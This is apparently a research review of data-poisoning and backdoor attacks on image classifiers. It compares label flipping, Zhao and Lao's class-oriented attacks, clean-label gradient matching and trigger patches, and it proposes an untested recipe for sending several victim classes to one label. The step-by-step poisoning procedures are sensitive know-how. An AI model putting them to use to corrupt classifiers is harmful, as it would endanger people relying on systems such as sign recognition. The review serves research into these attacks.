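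*Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (2019) states that the same relationship holds for a complete label-change matrix, so the share of class *i* that the network labels *j* equals the matrix entry for *i* and *j*. Nakkiran and Bansal tried several matrices, including a random one that left half of each class correctly labelled, and the predictions on new images closely matched the matrices.

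Which rule is the better guide depends on how the developer trains the model. When Zhu and colleagues trained a large network on CIFAR images with evenly spread wrong labels, its accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels grew. A linear classifier lost little accuracy when it used features from a network that had learned without those labels. It reached 95.7% accuracy on a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators had mislabeled 40% of the images. These errors were not deliberate, but the result suggests that an attacker would need to change closer to a majority of labels to succeed against this kind of training.

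Federated learning may follow neither rule, since Tolpegin and colleagues' model lost every dog when only 40% of the participants flipped their labels.

### One victim compared with nine

No published experiment on trigger-free attacks appears to vary the number of victim classes while keeping the attacking label fixed. The closest experiment is in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023), where the attacker changes only the labels in the training data but later adds a trigger to images to make the trained model misclassify them. The attacking label was "deer", and the victims were either trucks alone or all nine other CIFAR-10 classes.

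Their main method first trains a model on images that contain the trigger, then searches for labels that make training on clean images change the weights in a similar way. With 500 flips, or 1% of the labels, the attack succeeded on 87.2% of triggered images when trucks were the only victim class and 58.1% when all nine classes were victims. With 1,500 flips, the rates were 99.8% and 95.6%. Attacking nine classes therefore takes far fewer than nine times as many flips as attacking one, probably because the network only has to learn one trigger, which looks the same in every class. Without a trigger, classes such as stop signs and yield signs have only their natural resemblance in common.

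A simpler method in the same paper relabels images that already resemble the trigger. It needed 5,000 label flips to reach 94.8% with one victim class and 20,000 to reach 91.1% with nine. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images of trucks, so the attacker in the first case had relabelled all of them.

Accuracy on images without the trigger gives indirect evidence about ordinary label flipping. The clean network was correct about 92.5% of the time. If the poisoned network reproduced the wrong labels in the same proportion as the training data, its accuracy should be about 92.5% times the share of labels the attacker left unchanged.

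| Victim classes | Labels changed | Share of victims relabelled | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 50% | 87.9% | 87.8% |
| 1 | 5,000 | 100% | 83.3% | 82.8% |
| 9 | 5,000 | 11% | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| 9 | 10,000 | 22% | 74.0% | 76.1% |
| 9 | 20,000 | 44% | 55.5% | 56.5% |

The predictions are close in every row. Flipping 5,000 labels reduced accuracy by a similar amount whether the flips were all in one class or spread over nine. The results support the proportional rule for several victim classes at once and show no sign of a threshold at one half. It remains an assumption, though, that most of the new errors were "deer".

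### Forty-eight trucks

In Dahme's study of vehicle sounds, changing 48 labels from "truck" to "car" made the network classify 95.7% of held-out trucks as cars. Those 48 were 26% of the trucks in the training set, which contained about 182 of the roughly 260 truck recordings. The attack seems much smaller by Dahme's poisoning rate of 0.5%, which is 48 out of all of the roughly 9,600 recordings.

That is still only about half of what the majority rule requires. A network that memorised its labels would have misclassified about 26% of the trucks. Dahme's explanation is that too few correctly labelled trucks remained for the network to learn the class, but about 134 remained, nearly three times the number relabelled.

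Overlap between truck and car sounds could account for some of the difference. There were about 31 times as many cars as trucks, so a sound has to be 31 times as typical of trucks as of cars before "truck" becomes the more probable label. After the attacker relabels 26% of the trucks, the sound has to be about 66 times as typical. An ideal learner would change its answer only for sounds between these two limits, which have a 50% to 68% probability of being a truck in the clean data. The attack could move nearly all the trucks for such a learner only if nearly all of them fell in that range.

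The clean model may also have been bad at recognising trucks. Its accuracy was 87.6%, compared with about 84% for always answering "car". If it had recognised most trucks, losing them should have lowered accuracy by up to 2.6 points, but accuracy was still 87.6% after 48 flips. Dahme attributes the unchanged accuracy to normal variation between training runs. He also reports that the clean model labelled almost no trucks as cars, so if it did miss many trucks, it must have given them other labels. The paper does not include a confusion matrix for the clean model, which would show how many trucks it recognised.

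More flips made no difference:

| Labels changed | Share of training trucks | Trucks classified as cars |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 26% | 95.7% |
| 96 | 53% | 94.9% |
| 192 | more than 100% | 95.7% |

The last row cannot be right as reported, since the attacker could not have relabelled 192 of about 182 trucks. The results are also flat, so they don't show where the attack starts to work. Dahme acknowledges that he tested only one small network and that the high success rate partly reflects the small number of trucks. The study shows that attacking a rare class takes few changed labels in absolute terms, which the majority rule also predicts, since 92 flips would give "car" a majority among 182 trucks. It is weak evidence that relabelling a quarter of a class is generally enough.

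### Victims with no label of their own

The attacker does not have to outnumber any correct labels if the victim class has none. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) considers inputs from a class that is missing from the classifier's list of labels. For example, an attacker might add photographs of an unlisted type of sign to the road-sign data and label them all T. Even if there are only a few of these photographs, every training example of that sign is then labelled T.

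Yang and colleagues removed one of ten classes from the list and gave all its training images the label of one of the other nine. They trained a separate model for each of the 90 possible pairs. On CIFAR-10, the models gave the attacking label to 93.4% of held-out images from the missing class. On ten classes from TinyImageNet, a collection of more varied photographs, they gave it to 77.2%. Compared with clean models, accuracy on the nine listed classes fell by only 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 points on TinyImageNet.

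Some of this success would occur without poisoning, because a clean model must also give the unfamiliar images one of its nine labels. Averaged over all nine possible attacking labels, it assigns the attacker's label exactly one time in nine, or 11.1%. Poisoning therefore raised the rate by about 82 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 66 on TinyImageNet. The baseline for a particular pair of classes could be much higher, since a model never trained on cats, for example, might already label most of them as dogs.

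The CIFAR-10 result is close to the 94.8% that Jha and colleagues obtained by relabelling every truck, which also left no correctly labelled images of the victim class. Both attacks used about 5,000 images. Yang and colleagues always relabelled the whole missing class, so their results do not show how few images would be enough. They also used only one missing class at a time. Under the majority rule, several missing classes could share one attacking label without each needing a minimum number of poisons, but a real network would still need enough examples of each class to recognise new images of it.

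## Class-oriented attacks on neural networks: sending every class to one label

An attacker who can edit images as well as labels may have more effect with each poisoned example. Zhao and Lao tried this on neural networks in their work on whole-class attacks, first posted in July 2020 and published in 2022.

*Learning to Confuse* (Feng, Cai and Zhou, 2019) had already described a similar goal. The attacker picks a wrong label for each true one, then trains a neural network to add limited noise to the training images so that a classifier trained on them assigns those wrong labels to clean images. In principle, several classes could share a wrong label. But the main experiments altered every training image, and Zhao and Lao wanted to alter only some.

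### Two goals

In the all-to-one attack, which Zhao and Lao call "class-oriented error-generic", the attacker wants the network to give every input the attacking label T. In the one-victim attack ("class-oriented error-specific"), the attacker wants it to misclassify one class and classify the others correctly. Zhao and Lao give the example of a military image classifier. An all-to-one attack that makes it label every bird and plane as a missile could cause panic or even set off an anti-missile system. With a one-victim attack that makes it fail only on missiles, real ones could go unnoticed.

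The one-victim attack also uses an attacking label for its mislabelled poisons, but it counts as a success even if the victims get some other wrong label.

### Strengthening the true class, then changing the label

For the all-to-one attack, the attacker needs a copy of the trained network and makes each poison as follows:

1. Pick an image *x* from any class *k* other than T.
2. Find out how each pixel affects *f<sub>k</sub>* and *f<sub>T</sub>*, the network's scores for the true class and the attacking label.
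3. Move every pixel up or down by a fixed amount ε, in whichever direction lowers the loss below.
4. Repeat, stopping early if T's score rises or the true class's score falls.
5. Label the result T.

$$\ell(x) = \lambda f_T(x) - f_k(x)$$

Lowering this loss strengthens the evidence for the true class and weakens the evidence for T. The weight λ was 1 in the experiments. Zhao and Lao began with a version that lowered the scores of all the wrong classes, but later lowered only T's score to save computing time on datasets with many classes. They set ε to 0.3 for small images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a single step changes each pixel by almost a third of the range, which would be easy to see.

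The attacker makes a stop sign look more like a stop sign before labelling it "speed limit". Zhao and Lao hypothesize that if an image contains evidence only of its true class, training on it with the label T forces the network to expand the region it assigns to T as far as possible. If a photograph of a stop sign also contains something round, the network could fit the label "speed limit" by relying on the round shape, without changing how it treats ordinary stop signs. If the attacker removes the round shape, the network can fit the label only by associating the features of stop signs with speed limits.

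The size of the error explains little of this. In the first road-sign example, relabelling the photograph gave a slope of −0.80 on T's score. If the attacker first raises the score for "stop" from 2 to 5 and lowers T's from 1 to −1, the loss rises from 1.63 to 6.03, but the slope only reaches about −1, its limit. A well-trained network is confident about most of its training images, so a plain label flip already brings the slope close to that limit.

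Most of any advantage must therefore come from how the training step affects other images. For the network's last layer, one step on a poison *x* changes T's score on another image *x′* by

$$\Delta f_T(x') = \eta\,\big(1 - p_T(x)\big)\;\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$$

where η is the step size and φ is the list of internal features from which the last layer computes its scores. Once *p<sub>T</sub>* is near zero, the attacker can increase the effect only through φ. A poison with stronger stop-sign features has a larger dot product with real stop signs, and so moves them further toward T. This is only a partial account, since training changes the earlier layers too, and Zhao and Lao tested whether the attack works but not why.

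Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) provide some separate evidence for the mechanism in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. They slightly altered images of dogs so that a trained network classified them as cats, but kept the label "dog". A new network trained on such images then classified clean photographs of cats as dogs. So training on features of one class under another class's label can make a network misclassify unaltered images.

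That attack altered the whole training set, though, and no longer worked when a small amount of the data was clean. When 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images were clean, the network reached 85.3% accuracy, slightly better than the 82.3% it reached when trained on the clean images alone. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024), a later paper, tries to reduce the share of data that must be altered, but still describes attacks of this type as usually needing to alter 100%.

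*Truth Serum* (2022) tested a method closer to Zhao and Lao's, but its purpose was to make it easier to tell whether a particular example was in the training data. The attacker strengthened the example toward its true class, then added eight mislabelled copies of the result. This worked less well than mislabelling the unmodified example. The result counts only slightly against the hypothesis, because an exact copy has an obvious advantage when the attacker is targeting one example rather than a whole class.

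### Protecting the bystanders

Poisons made from one class tend to disturb the others. For the one-victim attack, Zhao and Lao therefore take the same number of images from every class and treat them in two ways:

| Image | Change to the pixels | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Victim class | Raise the true class's score and lower T's | T |
| Any other class | Raise the true class's score | True label |

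The correctly labelled images are meant to keep predictions for the bystander classes unchanged. With ten classes, they make up nine in ten poisons. A CIFAR-10 attack with 500 poisons therefore contains only 50 mislabelled images, and its poisoning rate is ten times the rate of mislabelled images.

### The all-to-one results

The attacks start from an already trained network. The most striking result is for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where accuracy fell from 74.9% to 6.7%. The share of other classes' images that got the attacking label rose by 85.6 percentage points, a measure called CTT. This rise is about 17 points larger than the fall in accuracy, so the clean network must have already misclassified many of the images that moved to the attacking label.

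In this experiment the network continued training for 20 rounds on only a single poisoned image, which no developer would do deliberately. Zhao and Lao address the objection that training on a single image would bias any network by noting that, on the smaller datasets, two older attacks did little under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10, the older attacks raised the error by about 8 points after 50 rounds, while the new attack raised it from 20% to about 70% within 20 rounds. This is good evidence that the altered image is more harmful than a mislabelled ordinary one, but it does not show what either would do if mixed with clean images.

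A more realistic CIFAR-10 experiment used 1,000 images, some of them poisoned, for further training and 9,000 for testing. The attacking label was "airplane".

| Poisoned share of the 1,000 images | Error, label flips | Error, Zhao and Lao | Reported CTT, label flips | Reported CTT, Zhao and Lao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.7% | 36.4% | 12.1% | 31.3% |
| 20% | 20.8% | 47.0% | 14.5% | 46.7% |
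| 30% | 23.1% | 49.5% | 17.5% | 49.8% |
| 40% | 26.1% | 51.8% | 21.4% | 52.4% |
| 50% | 30.1% | 55.4% | 26.5% | 57.1% |

A smaller run supports the earlier suspicion that the reported CTT includes a clean network's baseline of about 10%. With 100 images, 10 of them relabelled, the error matched the clean network's 18.95%, yet the reported CTT was 10.35%. With the baseline subtracted, about 24% of other classes' images moved to "airplane" when 10% of the data was poisoned, and about 52% when half was. For label flips, the figures are about 2% and 18%. The correction hardly matters for ImageNet, where one label in 1,000 has a tiny baseline.

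The new attack is clearly stronger than label flipping in every row, and the first 200 poisons produce most of its effect. The small run with 100 images suggests that the extra training alone does not harm the network.

Other results are harder to explain. With half the data poisoned, the reported CTT was higher for a set of 500 images (76.8%) than for 1,000 (57.1%), and only 14.9% for 100. The batches contained 128 images, so 20 rounds came to about 160 training steps for 1,000 images, 80 for 500 and 20 for 100. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of dataset size from that of the amount of training. Zhao and Lao report one figure per setting, with no range over repeated runs.

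At a lower step size, the single-image attack raised the error to 54.8%, about 36 points above the clean level, but raised the attacking label's share of predictions by only about 13 points. Using 100 or 500 copies of the image weakened the attack, so Zhao and Lao concluded that poisons need to be varied.

### One victim, nine bystanders

The one-victim attack on CIFAR-10 targeted trucks, and the attacking label was again "airplane". Half of the 1,000 images were poisons. Zhao and Lao compared their method with two kinds of plain label flipping, which left the images unaltered. One relabelled only the poisons that showed trucks, and the other relabelled the poisons from every class. The table gives the loss of recall in percentage points, so a negative number means that recall improved.

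| True class | Only trucks relabelled | All classes relabelled | Zhao and Lao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck (victim) | 8.0 | 18.4 | 51.1 |
| Automobile | −1.4 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Bird | −2.1 | 16.8 | −0.4 |
| Cat | −2.3 | 16.2 | 2.3 |
| Deer | 2.6 | 32.7 | 5.3 |
| Dog | 2.7 | 19.1 | 3.3 |
| Frog | −0.6 | 22.4 | −0.5 |
| Horse | −0.1 | 8.3 | 0.1 |
| Ship | −0.8 | 15.5 | 0.2 |
| Airplane (attacking label) | −3.0 | −13.1 | −7.1 |

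The method made the network misclassify about half of all trucks and did little harm to the bystander classes. Even for automobiles, the class most like trucks, recall fell by less than one point. Recall does not show how many of the misclassified trucks were classified as airplanes, but most of them probably were, since every mislabelled poison was a truck labelled as an airplane and the network also recognised more real airplanes.

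The loss also grew steadily with the number of mislabelled trucks, with no sign of a threshold that the attacker has to cross. At poisoning rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, trucks lost 7.9, 15.8, 28.6, 38.1 and 51.1 points.

The advantage over label flipping depends heavily on how strongly the network learns from the new data. Zhao and Lao used a step size of 0.00001 for the main comparison, a thousandth of the value with which the network's original training began. Their appendix gives the loss on trucks for other step sizes:

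| Step size | Only trucks relabelled | Zhao and Lao |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 4.5 | 27.8 |
| 0.00001 | 8.0 | 51.1 |
| 0.00004 | 25.5 | 66.6 |
| 0.0001 | 41.3 | 65.9 |

At the main setting, altering the images is more than six times as effective as relabelling them. At the largest step size, it is only 1.6 times as effective. With steps that large, plain label flips make the network misclassify roughly as many trucks as one would expect if it reproduced the proportions of its labels, since about half of the trucks in the new data are labelled "airplane". Much of the advantage in the main comparison therefore seems to come from choosing a setting in which ordinary wrong labels have little effect. A developer who trained a network from scratch would use much larger steps at first, which might further reduce the benefit of altering the images.

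On ImageNet, the one-victim attack added 100 poisons to 1,000 clean images and lowered the victim class's accuracy by 62 points. Zhao and Lao found the other classes somewhat harder to protect than on CIFAR-10, and suggest that separating one class's features from those of so many others is more difficult. Another possible reason, and a simpler one, is that 100 poisons cannot cover 1,000 classes, so at least 900 had no protective image.

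### Why some classes resisted

Automobiles and ships moved toward "airplane" less readily than other classes in the all-to-one attack. Zhao and Lao think this may be because these classes share structure with airplanes. Their method weakens the evidence for airplanes in each poison. If ships and airplanes share features, this may also weaken the ship features that the poison needs. That could explain why ships were harder to move, even though images that already lie near the boundary should need fewer wrong labels.

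The label-flipping results only partly support that explanation. When the attacker relabelled images from all classes without altering them, automobiles still lost the least, at 3.9 points, but ships lost 15.5, about as much as cats and birds. Automobiles therefore seem hard to attack in general, perhaps because the network recognises them well, while ships may resist only the altered images. These differences matter to an attacker with several victims, since deer lost eight times as many points as automobiles under the same recipe.

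Such rankings do not necessarily carry over to other attacks. In *MetaPoison* (2020), which targets single images, trucks were the hardest to attack and frogs the easiest.

The choice of attacking label made less difference. When the same frog image was given different wrong labels, the single-image attack had an average reported CTT of 79.2%, compared with 16.3% for a plain flip, though "horse" worked less well than other labels. On MNIST, Zhao and Lao labelled an altered 1 and an altered 6 as "4" and reported CTTs of 79.9% and 85.9%, respectively. The paper's comparison figures for an unaltered 6, a CTT of 32.9% and a test error of 19.0%, cannot both be right. Only about a tenth of the digits are 4s, so a network that classified digits as "4" that often would have an error of at least 23%.

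### The equations describe a different attack

Zhao and Lao first state each attack as a two-level problem, in which the attacker chooses poisons according to how the retrained network performs. For the all-to-one attack, the training part of the problem is

$$\hat{w}(P) = \arg\min_w \sum_{(x,\,y)\,\in\,D \cup P} \mathcal{L}(x,\, T;\, w)$$

Taken literally, this labels every training example T, including the clean ones. A network trained that way would always predict T, whatever poisons the attacker chose. In the experiments, only the poisons get the label T.

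The equations for the one-victim attack have a different problem, which is that their stated goal does not protect the other classes, although the method does. The attacker maximises the loss on the label "truck" for all validation images, so a network that never answers "truck" would score well even if it classified every bird as a frog.

In both methods, the attacker alters the images using a fixed network and never checks what retraining on them would do, so neither method solves a two-level problem. This makes the attack fast enough for ImageNet, but there is no evidence that the poisons are close to the best possible. Anyone reproducing the work from the equations alone would build a different attack.

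### Combining the methods for several victims

Neither attack sends a chosen group of classes to one label while sparing the rest, but the two methods combine easily. To push stop signs and yield signs toward "speed limit", the attacker would strengthen the true class in images of both, weaken the evidence for speed limits, and label them all "speed limit". Images of no-parking signs and genuine speed limits would keep their labels, and the attacker would only strengthen their true classes. For a set *V* of victim classes, the loss for an image of class *k* is

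$$\ell(x) = \begin{cases} \lambda f_T(x) - f_k(x) & \text{if } k \in V \quad \text{(label } T\text{)} \\ -f_k(x) & \text{otherwise} \quad \text{(label } k\text{)} \end{cases}$$

With one victim this is the one-victim attack, and with every class except T in *V* it is close to the all-to-one attack.

As the attacker adds victim classes, more of the poisons are mislabelled images and fewer are protective ones. With 500 poisons spread evenly over ten classes, three victim classes would mean 150 mislabelled images and 350 protective ones. Counting the clean data, there would be about 100 genuine airplanes, so most images labelled "airplane" would show something else. That might make the network favour "airplane" for the bystander classes too. The attacker could respond by adding more protective images and using fewer poisons for classes such as deer that are easily pushed to the attacking label.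 The several-victim objective described earlier, which weighs success on the victims against harm to everything else, could guide these choices, but the attacker would have to retrain the network to measure it.

Zhao and Lao did not test this combination, but their two label-flipping baselines provide a useful hint. They are also a small exception to the lack of trigger-free experiments that vary the number of victim classes. Both baselines apparently relabelled the same number of truck images as "airplane". Trucks lost 8.0 points when they were the only relabelled class and 18.4 when the attacker relabelled images from the other classes as well. The loss was also larger with the other classes included at every poisoning rate, step size and dataset size in the appendix.

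Attacking several classes at once may therefore take fewer changed labels per class than attacking one alone. One possible reason is that the network learns to predict "airplane" more often in general. Another is that, when only trucks are relabelled, the correctly labelled automobiles and other images make the network less likely to classify trucks as airplanes. Relabelling trucks and automobiles while leaving the other eight classes unchanged would help distinguish between these explanations.

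### Since 2022

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of these attacks, or a version for several chosen victim classes. Later work on damaging whole networks has mostly returned to lowering overall accuracy, and has treated the problem as harder than one would expect from Zhao and Lao's results. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) calls the existing attacks of this kind "underwhelming", and Engstrom and colleagues say it has been difficult even to lower accuracy by more than the share of poisoned data.

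Zhao and Lao easily raised the error by 17 points with 10% poisons, probably because their network had already been through its main training and was trained on the poisons last, in a small set of new data. If the main training used the standard 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, even 500 poisons would make up only about 1% of all the training data, but 50% of the new data. Neither percentage is comparable with the 2.5% in Engstrom and colleagues' attack, which mixes the poisons into the data from the start of training.

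Two of the newer methods could in principle serve a directional attack. *Exploring the Limits* starts from the parameters the attacker wants the trained model to have and derives a threshold for the share of poisons needed to reach them. The threshold is easy to compute and requires no training. An attacker could choose the parameters of a model that labels stop and yield signs as speed limits, but the paper uses the method to lower overall accuracy.

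*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, 2024) starts instead with a harmful training step and reconstructs data that would cause it. In a worst-case setting, the attack reduced networks to the accuracy of random guessing with as little as 1% poisoned data. Accuracy alone does not show whether the errors went toward one label.

Attacks that do specify the wrong label have mostly targeted something narrower than a whole class. In *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024), the attacker tries to make the model assign a chosen label to many different photographs of one object without lowering accuracy on clean data. This resembles the one-victim attack with an object in place of a class, but the attacker must keep the poisoned samples correctly labeled.

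## Correctly labelled poisons and triggers: from one image to whole classes

A clean-label attacker who wants a model to label stop signs "speed limit" slightly alters genuine photographs of speed limit signs and leaves the stop sign photographs unchanged. The altered photographs are still correctly labelled, so searching the training data for wrong labels won't reveal the attack. Early attacks of this kind on neural networks targeted a single known photograph. Researchers have since tried to target many photographs of one object, several objects and whole classes, generally with less success as the range of targets grew.

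### How a correct label can mislead a network

The attack that Shafahi and colleagues published in 2018 uses *feature collision*. The attacker looks for an image *z* that looks like a genuine speed limit *t* but has nearly the same internal features φ (the last layer's inputs) as the victim, a stop sign *v*:

$$\min_z \; \|\phi(z) - \phi(v)\|^2 \quad \text{with every pixel of } z \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } t$$

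When the developer trains the last layer on *z* with the label "speed limit", the model also gives the stop sign that label because its features are almost the same as those of *z*.

This works only while φ stays as it was when the attacker designed the poison. If the developer trains the whole network from scratch, φ changes and the match is lost. *MetaPoison* reports that feature collision never succeeded in that setting, at any poisoning rate. Even when the developer only fine-tuned an existing network, the attack failed unless the attacker also overlaid a copy of the victim at 30% opacity on every poison.

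### MetaPoison's attempts at wider goals

*MetaPoison* (2020) addresses the same two-level problem as Muñoz-González and colleagues, who worked back through 60 or more training steps. It computes only two steps ahead, but does so from 24 networks at different stages of training and adjusts the poisons to lower the loss averaged over the networks. It also repeatedly restarts the networks from new random values, because poisons designed on one network tend to fail on another.

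The main tests targeted one victim image at a time. The attacker altered 1% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, all from one class, and the researchers trained networks from scratch. They tried ten victim images for each pair of classes and six networks for each image. The networks gave the victim the attacking label in 40–90% of cases, depending on the pair of classes and the type of network. When the developer only fine-tuned a network, about 25 altered images were enough for a 100% success rate.

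The researchers then widened the goal in stages:

| Victims | Result |
|---|---|
| One image | 40–90% success with 1% poisons |
| More than ten variations of one image, or five different objects | Success rates in double digits |
| Every bird | Error rises by a few percentage points |
| Every image | Error rises by a few percentage points |

The results for birds and for all images may look better than they are. The researchers counted the rise in errors of any kind for these two goals, whereas an attack on one image succeeded only if the image received the attacking label. The share of birds that moved to one particular label could therefore be even smaller. The researchers suggest that broad goals are harder because the attacker's loss covers many held-out images, which places more constraints on the poisons. These figures describe one method from 2020, and stronger methods have appeared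 since.

The same researchers compared all 100 combinations of poison class and victim class. Trucks were the hardest victims to attack and also made the least effective poisons. Cars, cats, deer, frogs and horses tied for the most effective, so an attacker with several victims would probably want one of these five as the attacking label.

However, the comparison let the attacker alter an unusually large share of the training data. To save time, the researchers trained on only a tenth of CIFAR-10 and let the attacker change 10% of that subset, about as many images as it contains from one class. They also tested each combination with only five victim images and ten trained networks. In a separate test, success varied so much among 20 airplane images that they concluded the choice of image matters more than the choice of classes. The ranking of classes may therefore partly reflect which five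 images happened to come first in the test set.

A clean-label attacker may also run out of images to alter. With 1,000 equally large classes, the attacking label's own class makes up only 0.1% of the data. The researchers therefore tried altering images from all ten CIFAR-10 classes, 1% of the data from each, to push one bird toward a chosen label. The networks gave the bird that label 40–50% of the time. The experiment had only one victim, so it does not show that one attack can move several victim classes.

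Getting an image misclassified was easier than getting it assigned to a chosen class. When altered bird images made up 10% of the data, all 20 networks misclassified the victim bird, but their answers were scattered over several labels.

### Why several victims are harder than one

Many newer attacks, including Witches' Brew, use *gradient matching*. If the training data contained a stop sign labelled "speed limit", it would push the network's parameters in a certain direction at each training step. The attacker alters correctly labelled images so that together they push the parameters in about the same direction:

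$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(z_i, T) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(v_j, T)$$

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* are the *K* poisons and *v<sub>j</sub>* are the *M* victim images that the attacker has. The network learns roughly what it would have learned from mislabelled victim images, although every label in the data is correct.

Adding victims weakens the attack partly because the poison is matched to the average on the right. Suppose the victims' gradients are equally long and perpendicular to one another. The cosine between their average and any one of them is then 1/√*M*, which is 0.71 for two victims and 0.32 for ten, so a poison that matches the average perfectly is a poor match for each victim. Real victims' gradients are more alike than that, since the victims share the label T and often some visual features. Two photographs of the same stop sign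 should have more similar gradients than a stop sign and a yield sign, so adding a second photograph of the stop sign should weaken the attack less than adding a yield sign.

### Unseen views of one object

*Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) tested how well such poisons work on photographs the attacker does not have. The researchers used about 100 photographs of each of 20 cars, taken as the car turned through a full circle. When the attacker had only one view, Witches' Brew generally worked only on views close to it. In the main experiments, the attacker therefore had ten views of a car and altered 1% of CIFAR-10. The researchers measured success on the remaining views.

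They also changed the matching rule. Witches' Brew compares only the directions of the two average gradients. But a network usually classifies a correctly labelled image well already, so that image's gradient is small. If the victims' gradient is (3, 4) and the poisons' is (0.3, 0.4), the directions match perfectly, but the poisons push only a tenth as hard. The new rule multiplies the mismatch in direction by the squared distance between the gradients. Real directions never match perfectly, so the attacker also gains by making the poisons' gradient longer.

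The researchers also replaced the car with a bird species, which includes many individual birds. The table gives success on unseen photographs, averaged over four types of network.

| Victim | Photographs the attacker had | Witches' Brew | New matching rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One car | 10 | 63.7% | 83.2% |
| One bird species | 20 | 39.8% | 62.2% |

The attack's success rate was more than 20 points lower for a bird species than for a car, even though the attacker had twice as many photographs of the species. An attack on the whole class "bird" would probably do worse, because the class contains many species, but the researchers did not try one.

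The result also depends on how the developer prepares the images. Developers often crop and flip training images at random. When the attacker designed the poisons with this in mind but the developer didn't do it, the success rate on cars fell from 90.1% to 33.6% for one network. Saving the training images as compressed JPEG files cut the success rate to 0.07%, although the network also lost about 8 points of accuracy. Compression may destroy a faint pattern of pixels but doesn't change a label, so an attacker who keeps the labels correct gives up some reliability in exchange for being harder to notice.

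### Images that resist

An attack on a whole class also has to work on the images that are hardest to attack. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* studies how to predict which images these are. The researchers trained 100 clean networks for 40 rounds each and recorded how often they classified each test image correctly over 4,000 checks. From each CIFAR-10 class, they picked the 50 images recognised most consistently and the 50 recognised least consistently. They attacked each of these images separately, once for each of the nine wrong labels. Among planes, the attacks succeeded 47.3% of the time on the most consistently recognised images and 93.8% of the time on the least consistently recognised ones.

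Some of this gap may come from mistakes that a clean network already makes, but these could explain at most 11 points of it.

The measure is better at finding extreme cases than at ranking typical images. Over 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, so it explained about 2% of the variation. The pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet, where in one comparison gradient matching succeeded on 66% of the most consistently recognised images and only 25% of the least consistently recognised. The researchers think the networks had learned too little from 500 images per class for the measure to be reliable.

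For CIFAR-10, though, the result is discouraging for anyone attacking a whole class. A good classifier recognises most images of a class consistently, so most victims would be of the harder kind. Success rates also vary by class. Among the selected images, attacks on cats succeeded 92% of the time even with the least favourable attacking label, while attacks on planes succeeded only 74% of the time with the most favourable one.

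Dividing the poisons among several victims could make the attack less successful. When the attacker poisoned 1% of the data to attack a single dog, the success rate was 96% for the most consistently recognised dogs and 99% for the least. With 0.1%, the rates were 26% and 66%. An attacker who splits the 1% among ten victims has only 0.1% for each, unless poisons designed for one victim also help against another.

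### One rule for every victim

Triggers change the problem because the network can learn one rule, "this pattern means speed limit", and apply it to every victim class without changing how it classifies signs without the pattern.

An early attempt to combine triggers with correct labels shows that a shared pattern does not guarantee success on every class. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, used feature collision, but matched the poisons to stamped victims, meaning images with the trigger already on them. The poisons look like ordinary images of the attacking label, and the trigger itself never appears in the training data. To make the attack work on new images and with the trigger in any position, the attacker repeats these steps:

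1. Stamp the trigger at random places on a new random batch of victim images.
2. Pair each poison with a nearby stamped image in feature space, using each stamped image only once.
3. Alter each poison slightly to bring its features closer to those of its partner.

The researchers tested the attack on 20 ImageNet classes, adding 400 poisons to about 1,100 genuine images of the attacking label. They retrained only the last layer of the network, which suits the attack because it relies on fixed features. The trigger succeeded on 69.3% of held-out images with one victim class, and on 30.7% when the victims could come from any of the other 19 classes.

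Saha and colleagues compare the 30.7% figure with 5%, the rate for random guessing among 20 labels. That baseline is too high, because the network classified 88.5% of ordinary images correctly and so would give any particular wrong label to only about 0.6% of them on average. They attribute the fall from 69.3% to the variety of the victims, which a small set of poisons cannot represent in feature space. The attacker had 400 poisons in both cases, which came to about 21 per victim class when there were 19 victim classes. With 50 test images per class, the wider attack still succeeded on more images in total, about 290 compared with about 35 for the attack on a single class.

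The training data in that experiment did not contain the trigger. If the attacker also changes labels, the trigger can appear in the data, and the network can learn directly to link it to the attacking label. In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, Granziol and Flynn (2025) stamped a 2 × 2 pixel patch near the corner of 10% of the MNIST digits other than 0 and relabelled them as 0. They then trained a softmax classifier without hidden layers. Its accuracy on ordinary test digits was 87.75%, compared with 88.24% for a clean model, but the patch changed its prediction to 0 for 79.8% of the digits that both models had classified correctly.

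Their analysis of linear regression helps to explain how one patch can work on nine classes. The model has one output for each digit, and training aims for 1 on the recorded label and 0 on the others (the experiments used 10 instead of 1, which makes no difference to the argument). Suppose that the developer first fits the model without the patch and then adds the patch as an extra feature. Its weight for output *j* is

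$$\beta_j = \frac{x^\top e_j}{x^\top (I - P)\,x}$$

where *x* has a 1 for every training image with the patch and a 0 for the rest, *e<sub>j</sub>* lists the errors the model still makes on output *j*, and *P* removes whatever the other pixels already predict about the patch. If the patch is unrelated to the rest of the image, the weight is simply the average error on the stamped images.

Suppose that, before the patch is taken into account, the model gives every image a score of 1 for its true digit and 0 for the others. All the stamped images are labelled 0, so the output for 0 is too low by 1 on each, and the patch gets a weight of +1 for that output. The output for 7 is too high by 1, but only on the stamped 7s. If the nine victim digits are equally common, the average error across all stamped images is −1/9, which becomes the patch's weight for 7. A new 7 with the patch then scores 1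 for "0" and 8/9 for "7", so the model classifies it as 0.

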